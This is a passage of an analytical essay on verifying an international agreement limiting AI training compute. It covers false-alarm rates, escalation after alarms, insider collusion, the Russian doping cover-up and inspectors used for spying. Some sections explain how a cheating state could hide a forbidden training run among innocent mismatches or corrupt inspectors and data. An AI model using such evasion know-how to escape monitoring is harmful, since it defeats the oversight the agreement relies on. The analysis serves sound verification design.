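Bollfrass found that stricter IAEA inspections tended to go with more accurate intelligence estimates, even when inspectors checked only the accounts of declared plants. Their presence makes secret work harder to hide. Estimates of programmes that relied heavily on imports were typically less accurate, which is surprising because foreign purchases ought to leave a trail. American and British intelligence watched the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan buy nuclear equipment abroad and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Such errors are a reason for caution about tracing AI chips through sales records, though chips come from far fewer factories than centrifuge parts do.

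Access helps only if inspectors can reach the relevant site and examine it properly. The IAEA's visits to Iraq before 1991 did not cover the undeclared buildings. A former Argentine official claimed that when an American attaché asked to see the secret enrichment plant, the Argentines "organized a false visit in which everything was camouflaged". A staged visit may be worse than none, because it can leave the verifier more confident in a false conclusion.

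Timing is a bigger problem for AI than it was in most of these cases. At Kumchang-ri, inspectors took three days on site to settle a question that months of argument had left open, and the tunnels were still there when they arrived. In the running example, a state that could delay access for months would have finished its 29-day run and returned the chips to ordinary work before inspectors arrived. The agreement would therefore have to set the terms of access before anyone came under suspicion.

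## Setting the false-alarm rate and handling an alarm

When two states agree in advance on terms of access, they need to specify what triggers that access. If one record failing its check is enough, honest states will trigger it regularly, because equipment and software produce errors. Treating every failure as cheating will wreck the agreement, but a verifier that gets used to ignoring failures will miss the real violation.

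### What one alarm is worth

In the running example, the verifier makes 299 checks in 29 days, which for simplicity will count as a month here. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of checks on honest work produce a mismatch. The chance of at least one in a month is

1 − 0.999²⁹⁹ = 26 per cent.

An honest state would therefore set off a false alarm about once every four months. Since each state inspects the other, the two governments would have to deal with one roughly every two months.

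How much an alarm means also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose the state has a 5 per cent chance of carrying out a hidden run in any month, and the checks detect such a run 95 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 months, 50 would contain a hidden run, and about 48 of those would produce an alarm. About 246 of the 950 honest months would also produce an alarm. Only 48 of the 294 alarms, or 16 per cent, would mean cheating.

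In this case five alarms out of six are false, but a minister who hears that the system is "95 per cent reliable" may mistake that detection probability for the chance that an alarm is right. The share of false alarms rises as the agreement deters more cheating. If the chance of a hidden run fell to 1 per cent a month, less than 4 per cent of alarms would be right.

Still, 16 per cent is about three times the original 5 per cent. That is enough to justify a closer look, but far too little to justify an accusation.

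### Where innocent mismatches come from

Hardware faults cause some mismatches. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 random memory errors per billion hours of a device's work. Such errors hardly matter if a check repeats one chip-hour, but they would affect at most about 0.03 per cent of checks that repeat an hour's work by 10,000 chips.

Ordinary software causes mismatches too. Computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and AI chips don't always add in the same order. Some models also consist of many specialised parts and send each request to whichever suitable part is free, so the answer to one customer can depend on what others asked at the same moment. Baker and colleagues think developers can remove these differences for inference by recording the random numbers used, re-running whole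 batches of requests together, and using whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of addition doesn't matter.

Even when a mismatch comes from a forbidden run, the verifier may not know whom to blame. A company might have acted alone, or a customer might have misused rented chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, since they should notice them sooner than a foreign verifier would. A government that stayed silent would then look complicit. In the running example, silence would be fairly weak evidence of complicity, because an honest government could easily overlook what 1 per cent of its country's chips were doing.

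### Making an alarm mean more

The simplest improvement is to repeat a failed check. If a random fault caused the mismatch, the mismatch will almost certainly disappear on the repeat, whereas a false log entry will fail again. The verifier could also wait for several mismatches before raising an alarm. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor with a similar rule, which raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive readings look wrong.

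| Rule for raising an alarm | Honest months with an alarm | Hidden runs detected | Chance that an alarm means cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mismatch in 299 checks | 26% | 95% | 16% |
| 2 mismatches in 299 checks | 3.7% | 80% | 53% |
| 3 mismatches in 628 checks | 2.6% | 95% | 66% |
| 1 mismatch in 299 checks that recurs on a repeat | 0.03% | 95% | 99% |

The figures in the last row hold only if every innocent mismatch is random. Suppose half of them come from a software bug that gives the same wrong answer each time. Repeating the check would then remove only the other half. An honest state would still set off an alarm in 14 per cent of months, and an alarm would mean cheating only 26 per cent of the time. A third or fourth repeat would make almost no difference.

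When repeating a check doesn't help, a different kind of evidence can. For example, a power meter might show an unusual reading during 80 per cent of hidden runs and 5 per cent of honest months. After a failed log check, an unusual reading would raise the chance of cheating from 16 to 76 per cent, while a normal reading would lower it to 4 per cent, slightly below what it was before the alarm.

This works only if the log check and the meter don't go wrong for the same reason. A new version of the weather software, for example, might give different results and also use more power. If such changes caused unusual meter readings in half of the log check's false alarms, a failed log check plus an unusual reading would mean cheating only 24 per cent of the time. The verifier should look at how often past false alarms came with unusual readings before treating the two signals as separate evidence.

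### How the IAEA sets its threshold

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem, because no plant can measure its material perfectly. Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, describe the basic calculation:

material balance = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

With perfect measurements and no losses, the apparent loss would be zero. In practice, the system raises an alarm when the apparent loss exceeds a threshold of two to three standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical size of the combined measurement error. If the errors follow a bell curve, an honest plant triggers a false alarm 2.3 per cent of the time at a threshold of two standard deviations and 0.13 per cent of the time at three.

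The stricter threshold also misses more thefts. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 kg and a state removes 8 kg of plutonium, the amount the IAEA treats as significant. A threshold of two standard deviations would catch this half the time, and a threshold of three only 16 per cent of the time. If better instruments halved the standard deviation, the figures would rise to 98 and 84 per cent.

The IAEA chooses its false-alarm probability before running the test and generally keeps it small, for example 1 per cent, to limit the number of false leads inspectors have to follow. Choosing it in advance also stops either side from moving the threshold after seeing the result. An alarm leads inspectors to investigate the cause of the difference, as *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests* explains, but it is not itself a finding of a violation.

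An AI agreement could adopt the 1 per cent figure, but it should apply to the whole month. If each of the 299 checks had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, an honest state would set one off in 95 per cent of months. A monthly rate of 1 per cent requires a rate per check of about 1 in 30,000. An honest state would then set off a false alarm roughly once in eight years, and 83 per cent of alarms would be caused by cheating.

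The two states would have to show that the equipment can achieve this false-alarm rate. NIST explains, in its guidance on testing radiation detectors, that such a trial needs a required false-alarm rate and a required confidence level. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 30,000, the states would need about 90,000 trial checks on honest work with no mismatches. At ten checks a day that would take almost 25 years, so they would have to run the trial much faster, before the agreement came into force.

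### Whether a cheater can hide among false alarms

Cankaya argues that random sampling has to catch only one instance of cheating by a covert adversary, because such an adversary can't risk being caught even once. Defending against such a state would therefore take far fewer resources than defending against an open attacker.

Readers who commented on the design replied that this works only if a flag means cheating, and they expected its AI inspectors to flag a lot of innocent work. A cheater could then keep its violations about as rare as the innocent flags, and the verifier would gradually learn to dismiss both. If the verifier followed up only one alarm in ten, a hidden run with a 95 per cent chance of setting one off would have less than a 10 per cent chance of being investigated.

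How easily a state can hide a run depends on how many innocent mismatches there are. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the 29-day run is hard to hide, because it adds about three mismatches to an expected 0.3. The slow run, which uses 1,000 chips for 289 days, is much easier to hide. Over that period, the verifier would expect about three mismatches from an honest state and six from a cheating one. If it raised an alarm only at seven or more, to keep false alarms to about 3 per cent, it would catch the run 39 per cent of the time. With no innocent mismatches, it would catch the same run 95 per cent of the time.

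A state could also create this kind of cover for the fast run by tolerating buggy software and careless records. If its innocent mismatch rate reached 1 per cent, a month without cheating would produce about three mismatches and a month with cheating about six. The agreement should therefore limit the mismatch rate and require a state that exceeds the limit to fix its systems or accept more checks. Under a similar IAEA rule, an operator's failure to meet agreed measurement standards can count as an anomaly (an unusual condition that might point to diversion).

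Making ten times as many checks would also help. The verifier would then have to distinguish about 30 mismatches from about 60, and it would rarely confuse the two, but somebody would have to deal with about 30 innocent mismatches every month.

The two sides of this dispute agree on more than they first appear to. Cankaya accepts that deterrence weakens if a cheater can pass off anomalies as malfunctions, and that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every bug as a violation. The design includes tests to identify the usual false positives and an agreed procedure that ends by attributing an anomaly to either error or malice, but Cankaya leaves open what that procedure would involve.

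One critic accepted that capturing the evidence looks like a solvable engineering problem and that re-running inference exactly is less of a burden than they had thought. Another worried mainly about AI inspectors judging how a model was used, which they contrasted with a fixed limit on operations. The running example has a fixed limit, so this objection has less force there, although training is harder to re-run exactly than inference.

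The critics are right that a single detection achieves nothing if the verifier ignores it. But an alarm can deter a state even when most alarms are false, if each one leads to a follow-up check that can distinguish a bug from a training run. One reader of the design suggested cheap, coarse monitoring in which a verdict of "potentially training" would prompt an inspection.

### From a question to a pause

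Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly costly responses to ambiguous evidence. The table applies them to the running example, with illustrative triggers, deadlines and decision-makers. Days are counted from the first mismatch.

| Response | Trigger | Deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | One mismatch | Answer within 24 hours | Inspectors on duty |
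| Focused investigation | The mismatch recurs on a repeat | Finished by day 4 | Chief inspector |
| More intrusive access | Nobody finds an innocent cause | Access by day 6 | Chief inspector, after consulting a joint commission |
| Temporary pause | Other evidence also points to a hidden run, or the state refuses access | Starts on day 7 and lasts up to a week | Automatic unless both states agree to stop it |
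| Penalties | The evidence establishes a breach | Decision by day 30 | Governments |

The verifier has to begin the early steps on little evidence because the hidden run is so short. With ten checks a day, there is a 50% chance that the first mismatch from the run appears within a week. Even with 628 checks a month, waiting for three mismatches would typically take until about day 12. The verifier can ask for an explanation after one mismatch and save the more serious steps for stronger evidence.

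A request for clarification will settle many cases. Baker and colleagues note that studies of arms control have found permanent consultative commissions helpful for this. In a focused investigation, the verifier samples much more work from the suspect chips and interviews the people who run them. The investigation takes up the prover's time, which gives an honest state a reason to keep its records in order.

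More intrusive access exposes more of the prover's secrets. A compliance test would normally reveal only whether the work passed. After an alarm, the verifier could ask for more detailed results, then for people as well as programs to examine the records. Baker and colleagues would start with the prover's own relevant employees and let the verifier's staff read the code only later.

A pause is an emergency measure, and its cost depends on its scope. At the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, stopping 10,000 chips for a week would cost about $3.4 million, while stopping all one million declared chips would cost $336 million. Pausing declared chips would not stop a run in a hidden building.

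The deadlines are much tighter than in nuclear practice. The IAEA can give as little as two hours' notice for some visits to a site where its inspectors are already working. But it usually has up to 60 days after an inspection to report the results to the state, which is twice the length of the hidden run. It must consult the state before getting extra access in suspicious circumstances, and its standard agreements provide for such access with the state's consent.

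The accused state could block any step that required its consent, so inspectors control the early steps in the table and the pause goes ahead by default. A hostile verifier could abuse this power to disrupt its rival's work, so the agreement should limit the number of pauses each year and compensate a state when inspectors find no violation.

Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, to deter a state from combining several ambiguous violations into a large one. In the running example, such a penalty after a single unconfirmed alarm would fall on an honest state five times out of six. These penalties make more sense when a state shows a pattern of unexplained mismatches or repeatedly misses its deadlines.

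### What happens after detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection won't deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He developed the point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" Governments were putting great effort into catching cheaters, he wrote, but they also needed to study how a cheater might escape punishment once caught.

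*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) explains Iklé's distinction between *restorative* and *punitive* measures. A restorative measure returns the military situation to what it would have been without the agreement. In the running example, the other state might carry out its own run of 10²⁵ operations. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A cheater that loses nothing when caught still gains on average, even with a 95 per cent chance of detection.

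Punitive measures leave the cheater worse off than if it had complied, but they are expensive for the injured state too. Iklé thought the injured state had to be visibly ready to spend more on defence and to risk a faster arms race. He doubted that governments would keep this up, since an injured government might not want to endanger its other policies, and people around the world would soon forget the violation.

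Roberts adds that when many countries belong to an agreement, those not threatened by a violation may have little interest in enforcing the agreement. They may also find it easier to argue about the evidence than to act on it. If everyone knew that the false-alarm rate was high, these countries would have a respectable excuse for not acting.

Critics of the Plan A scenario argued in 2026 that, although the plan would make cheating visible and give it serious consequences, people under great pressure would still have to decide whether an odd reading was an accounting error or a secret project. Leaders who had staked their reputations on the agreement might explain the evidence away. The critics proposed a published standard of conduct for those leaders, including a commitment to tell the truth even when doing so is damaging.

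A pledge like that seems unlikely to restrain a leader who is already fooling themselves. Requiring someone to decide openly not to act would probably help more. If an investigation starts automatically, a leader who wants to stop it has to give reasons in writing, and other officials can compare those reasons with the false-alarm rate measured in trials. The states can also agree on penalties for each kind of breach before either is under suspicion. This wouldn't force a government to impose them, but it would leave less to argue about in the few days before a hidden run finished.

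## Guarding against colluding insiders

Seals, logs and alarms depend on people. A bribed inspector can ignore a broken seal, and an engineer under orders can swap a meter. The usual protection is *separation of duties*, dividing a task so that no person or organisation can falsify the result alone. For instance, a company doesn't let the employee who approves invoices also pay them.

A *two-person rule* applies this to a single action. The US armed forces require at least two qualified people to be present when anyone works on a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to recognise when the other does something wrong. In the running example, the verifier could require people to enter the room that holds its monitoring equipment in pairs.

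*Splitting a key* does the same for a digital secret. Suppose the secret is 7. Its owner picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives one holder the point (1, 10) and another the point (2, 13). Two points fix a line, so the holders can recover the secret together. One point alone is useless, because some line connects it to every possible secret. Real systems use remainders instead of ordinary numbers and can require, for example, any three of five holders. The ceremonies that create a proof system's parameters also divide a secret among several people.

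### When both guards fail together

Suppose each of two guards has a 5 per cent chance of turning corrupt, and a cheater needs both. If nothing links the guards, the chance that both fail is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent.

But people often turn corrupt for the same reason, such as a shared grievance or a recruiter who knows them both. If every cause that affects one guard also affects the other, both fail together 5 per cent of the time and the second guard adds nothing. The table also includes a case in between, with a 1 per cent chance of a cause that corrupts everyone and separate causes making up the rest of each guard's 5 per cent.

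| What links the guards | Two guards both fail | Three guards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25% | 0.0125% |
| A 1% chance of a shared cause | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Every cause is shared | 5% | 5% |
| One government commands them all and decides to cheat | 100% | 100% |

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), nuclear security specialists Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan warn managers not to assume that insiders won't conspire. In one of their cases, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards shot her dead in 1984. Both were Sikhs, and the Indian army had recently attacked Sikhism's holiest shrine.

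Sagan argued in a 2004 article that extra guards can make a site less secure, partly because each guard may rely on the others to keep watch and partly because each is another possible traitor. The second problem is worst when one person can do the damage alone. If ten people each hold a complete key, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 40 per cent.

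When the prover is a state, the verifier should count only the guards whom that state can't command. If a cheating state has a 5 per cent chance of corrupting each foreign guard, using one guard from each side leaves a 5 per cent risk, because the state has to corrupt only the foreign one. Two independent foreign guards reduce the risk to 0.25 per cent. Duties therefore have to be divided between states, because dividing them within one state offers no protection against its government. Similarly, if any three of five holders can use a key and three of the five are citizens of one state, that state can use it alone. Requiring a share from each state prevents this, although either state can then block the key's use.

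### How Russia defeated its drug tests

Russian doping is an unusually well-documented case of a state corrupting a verification system from inside. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) relied on a Russian agency, RUSADA, to run drug testing in Russia, and on a Moscow laboratory to analyse samples. Both were formally independent of the government, but in *The Independent Person Report*, which WADA commissioned, McLaren (2016) found that the sports ministry was controlling the results.

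From at least late 2011 until August 2015, the laboratory told the ministry whenever a first test suggested that an athlete had doped. A deputy minister then decided whom to protect, and the laboratory reported those athletes' samples as negative. McLaren traced 643 positive samples that went through this procedure and considered that number a minimum.

At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, foreign experts worked in the laboratory, so its staff couldn't simply falsify the results. Russia swapped the samples instead, and no Russian athlete tested positive at those Games. Testers divide each athlete's urine between two bottles and keep the second sealed in case of a dispute. The cap is meant to show whether anyone has opened the bottle, but the FSB, Russia's security service, had found a way to remove the caps and put them back. At night, accomplices passed protected athletes' bottles out of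 the secure area through a hole in the wall, replaced the contents with clean urine the athletes had given earlier, and returned the bottles before morning.

That December, after a German television documentary about Russian doping, WADA decided to collect the samples stored in Moscow. It told the laboratory ten days in advance, which gave the laboratory another opportunity to tamper with them. The laboratory destroyed more than 1,400 samples, and the FSB opened others overnight so that staff could replace their contents.

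Grigory Rodchenkov, who had directed both laboratories, described the scheme to the *New York Times* in May 2016. He was a compromised witness because he had designed a steroid mixture for the athletes and helped swap the samples. McLaren therefore compared his account with physical evidence from bottles that were by then in Switzerland.

A forensic examiner showed that someone could remove a bottle's cap and leave only scratches that were clear under a microscope but too faint for an untrained eye. Twelve of 13 Moscow bottles had such scratches. Rodchenkov had said that one of the 13 was never opened, and the examiner, who didn't know which, found no scratches on that one. A random guess would have picked it one time in 13, so the result supports Rodchenkov's story but doesn't prove it. The DNA evidence was harder to explain away, because the urine in three Moscow samples didn't match the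 athletes who had supposedly given it.

All 11 of the Sochi bottles the examiner checked had scratches too, although McLaren had chosen them from a group already under suspicion. Six of 40 Sochi samples contained more salt than a healthy person produces, which fits Rodchenkov's account that staff added salt to make the clean urine match the density on record. The investigators didn't find Rodchenkov's fingerprints or DNA on the bottles. In 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 athletes of doping at Sochi because the evidence against them as individuals was too weak, even though the evidence of the scheme was strong.

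The tamper-evident caps used at Sochi recorded the tampering, but more than two years passed before anyone examined them closely enough to notice. An AI agreement that relies on seals should specify who examines them, with what instruments and how often.

### The altered laboratory data

WADA needed the Moscow laboratory's database to pursue individual athletes. Russian authorities refused access for years, saying the laboratory was part of a criminal investigation. In October 2017, a whistleblower gave WADA a 2015 copy of the database. The next year, WADA lifted RUSADA's suspension on condition that it received the authentic data, and in January 2019 its experts copied the database in Moscow.

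Hundreds of probable positive results had disappeared from the later of the two copies, according to WADA (2021). Someone had also planted messages to make it look as if Rodchenkov had extorted money from athletes. AP (2019), which obtained WADA's confidential report, described a round-the-clock effort to change the data before the experts arrived. RFE/RL's *WADA's Probe Into 300 Russian Athletes Shows Manipulation* reports that the files of 145 athletes, about half of those under investigation, showed signs of tampering.

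RUSADA contested the findings before the Court of Arbitration for Sport in *WADA v. RUSADA* (2020), arguing that nobody could show the whistleblower's copy was genuine. WADA's experts replied that deleted files they had recovered from the 2019 data matched the earlier copy. The laboratory's system administrator admitted setting the system's date back to 2015 and deleting files and log entries, but called this routine maintenance.

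The arbitrators found deliberate manipulation and accepted that WADA could prove enough of it without the whistleblower's copy. The changes were made between November 2018 and January 2019, when the Investigative Committee, the state body whose criminal inquiry had kept WADA out, controlled the laboratory. RUSADA (2021) called the court's assessment flawed and one-sided but did not appeal.

RUSADA also argued that it had no control over whoever changed the data. The arbitrators held it responsible anyway, reasoning that a government could otherwise interfere in the system without consequences. An AI agreement needs a similar rule, or a state could blame every false log on a company it secretly controls. In its legal note on the case, WADA (2021) complained that the arbitrators had cut the penalties from four years to two without fully explaining why.

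The data still led to 302 sanctions against 291 athletes by April 2026, as reported in The Star's *Doping-Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA* (2026). Four rowers were added in November, according to the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges the CAS ADD decision sanctioning four rowers*. That was more than 11 years after the scheme ended, which is far too slow for a violation that takes 29 days.

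WADA was lucky to have a leaked earlier copy of the laboratory's database. If the laboratory had been required to send WADA a cryptographic fingerprint of the database every night, WADA could have easily detected any later change without a leak. But the fingerprints wouldn't have revealed entries that were false from the start.

### Corruption on the verifier's side

A state can also corrupt the people who check it. McLaren recounts how corrupt officials in international athletics helped delay positive results. In 2020 a French court convicted Lamine Diack, the former head of the sport's world federation, of corruption linked to the cover-up of Russian doping. Rodchenkov says the FSB also followed a WADA observer at Sochi so it could warn the people swapping samples if he came to the laboratory at night.

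Inspected states usually have some say in who inspects them. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a state can reject an inspector, and the agency then proposes another. This helps keep out spies, but a state can also use it to remove the most capable inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred several inspectors, about a third of the IAEA's most experienced group there by the agency's count. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states reject inspectors from a list in advance, but not after they receive notice of an inspection. An AI agreement could adopt that rule and also limit the number of rejections.

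Mixed-nationality teams make recruitment harder, because a corrupt inspector has to deceive a colleague who answers to a different government. They help less against bribery, since a rich state can pay people of any nationality. Choosing teams at random helps against bribery. Suppose a state has recruited two of the verifier's 40 inspectors. If inspectors work in randomly chosen pairs, those two will be sent together on average once in 780 visits. But an accomplice in the office that plans the visits could send them together every time. The verifier should therefore draw lots shortly before each visit, with people from more than one country watching.

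*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests stationing full-time auditors inside the riskiest AI organisations, as the US nuclear regulator has done at power plants since 1978. An auditor who is there every day learns what normal work looks like and may notice when 10,000 chips are being used for something else. But the host also has years to befriend or recruit the auditor. Rotating auditors regularly limits this risk, but some of their local knowledge is lost each time.

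Laboratories can be corrupt too, so the Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two to analyse any sample that leaves the site. The verifier of an AI agreement could similarly have computing centres in two countries re-run the same logged jobs. It could also include logs that it knows to be false, and a centre that passed one would be either careless or corrupt. The centres should use independently written software where possible, so that they don't share bugs.

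### Whistleblowers and interviews

Whistleblowing and staff interviews both rely on a large group being hard to keep quiet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates them as likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and think whistleblower programmes depend on the "number and loyalty of accomplices" and interviews on how well the accomplices can lie. Their caution seems better founded when the prover is a government, since a government can choose loyal people and threaten the rest.

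A government can also block or alter messages. Ordinary encryption won't protect an engineer who is under video surveillance or whose computer the state has compromised. Baker and colleagues propose that the prover regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier secures. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that employees who reported something wouldn't stand out. The state might send impostors, but the verifier could test whether they knew the jobs they claimed to do, and any impostor could reveal the deception.

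An employee may also hold useful evidence without knowing of a violation. Baker and colleagues would let employees check the declarations that concern their own work. In the running example, a technician might point out that no meteorologists have ever worked with the cluster declared as a weather-forecasting system. A careful state would try to prevent this by telling each person as little as possible.

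The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee an interview to prevent misconduct by the interviewers, but an official in the room could also frighten the researcher into silence. McLaren did not try to interview people living in Russia, because potential witnesses there had been afraid to talk to an earlier inquiry. Lie detectors are unlikely to solve the problem, since scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, as Scher notes. Scher would use them at most as a prompt for further investigation.

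Scher also proposes that at least five employees from different divisions sign regular statements that no forbidden research is under way. This would make it harder for a company to hide a project from its own government, but a government that ordered the project could also order the employees to sign.

Several incentives might persuade people to speak. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds that people working on a secret project may fear what they are building. Rewards can also attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms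 the claim. It is sensible to require such confirmation for any insider's story. Rodchenkov's claims led investigators to bottles they could examine, whereas American analysts accepted an Iraqi defector's invented account of mobile laboratories without comparable proof.

### How many people a hidden run would need

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three well-known AI models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. The lists aren't strictly comparable, and they probably leave out many people who built or maintained the data centres. But a state that repeated known methods and didn't need a commercial product could manage with far fewer people.

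If n people know about the run and each independently has a chance r of reporting it in time, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

| People who know | Each has a 1% chance of reporting | Each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 30 | 26% | 3% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |

Nobody knows the right value of r, and in a closed state it may be tiny. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of people, yet it took about 16 years for a defector to reveal its scale. Insiders' chances of reporting aren't independent either, since one arrest could silence everyone. Once training has begun, a report must arrive within weeks to stop it.

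The number of people involved depends on where the state hides the run. A run on declared chips requires some engineers, a few officials and the staff who manage the cluster. A secret building also requires construction workers, equipment suppliers, guards and finance staff. Whistleblowers are therefore most promising for finding hidden sites, where technical monitoring is weakest.

Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. Fewer human engineers would then have to keep a violation secret, though a state would probably still need people to build and maintain the data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring that AI systems that work as engineers be trained to refuse forbidden work and report it. A state could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation and could report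 it.

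## Protecting the inspected state from a spying verifier

Cameras, interviews and resident technicians help a verifier catch cheating, but they would also help it spy. Cankaya therefore considers a worst case in which a foreign government and all its companies work together to steal the prover's model weights, code and training data. A military planner might also want to know where each data centre is and which power lines it depends on.

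### Why access that reassures also exposes

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the conflict between checking compliance and protecting secrets is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state could secretly arm and another monitors it. Let p be the probability that the monitoring detects secret arming. An agreement has to meet two conditions:

- *Transparency*: p is high enough that the monitored state would rather comply than risk getting caught.
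- *Security*: the access needed to reach p doesn't reveal so much that the other state would rather exploit it, by attacking or building up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

The probability of detection, p, therefore has a minimum that the verifier needs and a maximum that the inspected state can accept. If the verifier needs 80 per cent but any access that gives more than 60 per cent would reveal too much, no agreement can work, even if both states would prefer one. A better sensor might solve the problem by detecting more while revealing less. If satellites alone can reach the minimum, the states don't need inspections.

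In the model, if access revealed nothing except compliance, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the monitored state could allow more access. This may not hold for AI, because the model treats arming only as a cost. A large training run also produces something a company can sell, so a state gives up more by holding back.

The agreements that succeeded mostly fit the theory. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies and newspapers could count without inspections. They never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so inspectors would have had to go inside them, and Britain feared this would reveal how low its military stocks were. In the Cold War, the SALT I agreement relied on satellites for verification.

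The INF Treaty is a better test because it did need inspectors. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then decided that it couldn't accept them itself. Its later proposal gave inspectors access to only one missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Both sides understood that some violations might escape detection.

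Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the risk. They concluded that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This fits the theory, but it also shows why the theory is hard to test. The theory depends on how dangerous leaders believe access to be, and leaders who want an agreement may persuade themselves that the danger is small.

Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worst where a state keeps other secrets in the same place as the thing it has agreed to limit. An AI data centre is an extreme case, since the chips that inspectors want to check also hold model weights and customers' data. Daley adds in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that better AI analysis would help a verifier both detect violations and infer other secrets from the same records. Records that seemed safe to share when the states signed the agreement might therefore become too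 revealing a few years later.

### How American intelligence used the UN inspections in Iraq

In the 1990s the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for forbidden weapons and monitored more than 300 sites, many of them by camera. Inspectors collected the tapes in person until March 1996, when radio relays began sending the pictures to Baghdad. Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, that they had hidden antennas in the relays to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders, and that they had placed some of the relays near important military communication links.

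American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting international inspections but went ahead because the stakes were high and they thought discovery unlikely. They did not tell UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, or his successor, Richard Butler. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* distinguishes this operation from an earlier one, known to UNSCOM's leaders, that eavesdropped on Iraq's security services to uncover hidden weapons. The later operation's antennas collected ordinary military messages that were no use to the inspectors.

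Gellman relied on documents and anonymous sources, and Ekeus doubted the story. He said Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything that didn't belong. If Gellman was right, a host state can have frequent access to a foreign device and still miss what is hidden inside.

UNSCOM had already lost access to Iraq when the newspaper reports appeared, because Iraq refused to let the inspectors back after American and British air strikes in December 1998. But according to *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, a chapter of Britain's official Iraq inquiry, the allegations were part of the reason for replacing UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC. UNMOVIC recruited its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments. Intelligence agencies could give it information but could expect none in return.

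The Arms Control Association's *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* recounts that Iraq refused to cooperate with UNMOVIC too, calling it a repackaged UNSCOM. The article also notes that Iraq had little incentive to comply because the UN had offered only to suspend sanctions in return. Past spying was therefore probably not the only cause of the four-year gap in inspections.

The fear of spying had done damage earlier, in Iraq. Coe and Vaynman cite reports that the CIA used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting against Saddam Hussein. The organisation that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam, and nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like its offices or his palaces. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, think Saddam mainly feared being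 overthrown, and reject the common view that he was trying to deter Iran.

Iran now makes a similar argument. The United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in 2025 and again in 2026, and in June the IAEA called its lack of access to them a "proliferation concern", according to Space War's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*. In November, Iran rejected unlimited inspections while military threats continued, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. Iran's fear is understandable, but a state with something to hide would give the same reason.

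### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention is designed to limit what inspectors learn without keeping them out. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the inspected state a right to *managed access*, under which it may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also restrict chemical analysis to checking whether particular banned substances are present, and limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random.

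In return, the state must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors must use the least intrusive methods that will work and may not keep irrelevant material. Nobody from the accusing country may be on the team.

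Nobody knows how well these rules would work in a serious dispute. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) still called such a request "uncharted territory" more than 20 years after the convention came into force.

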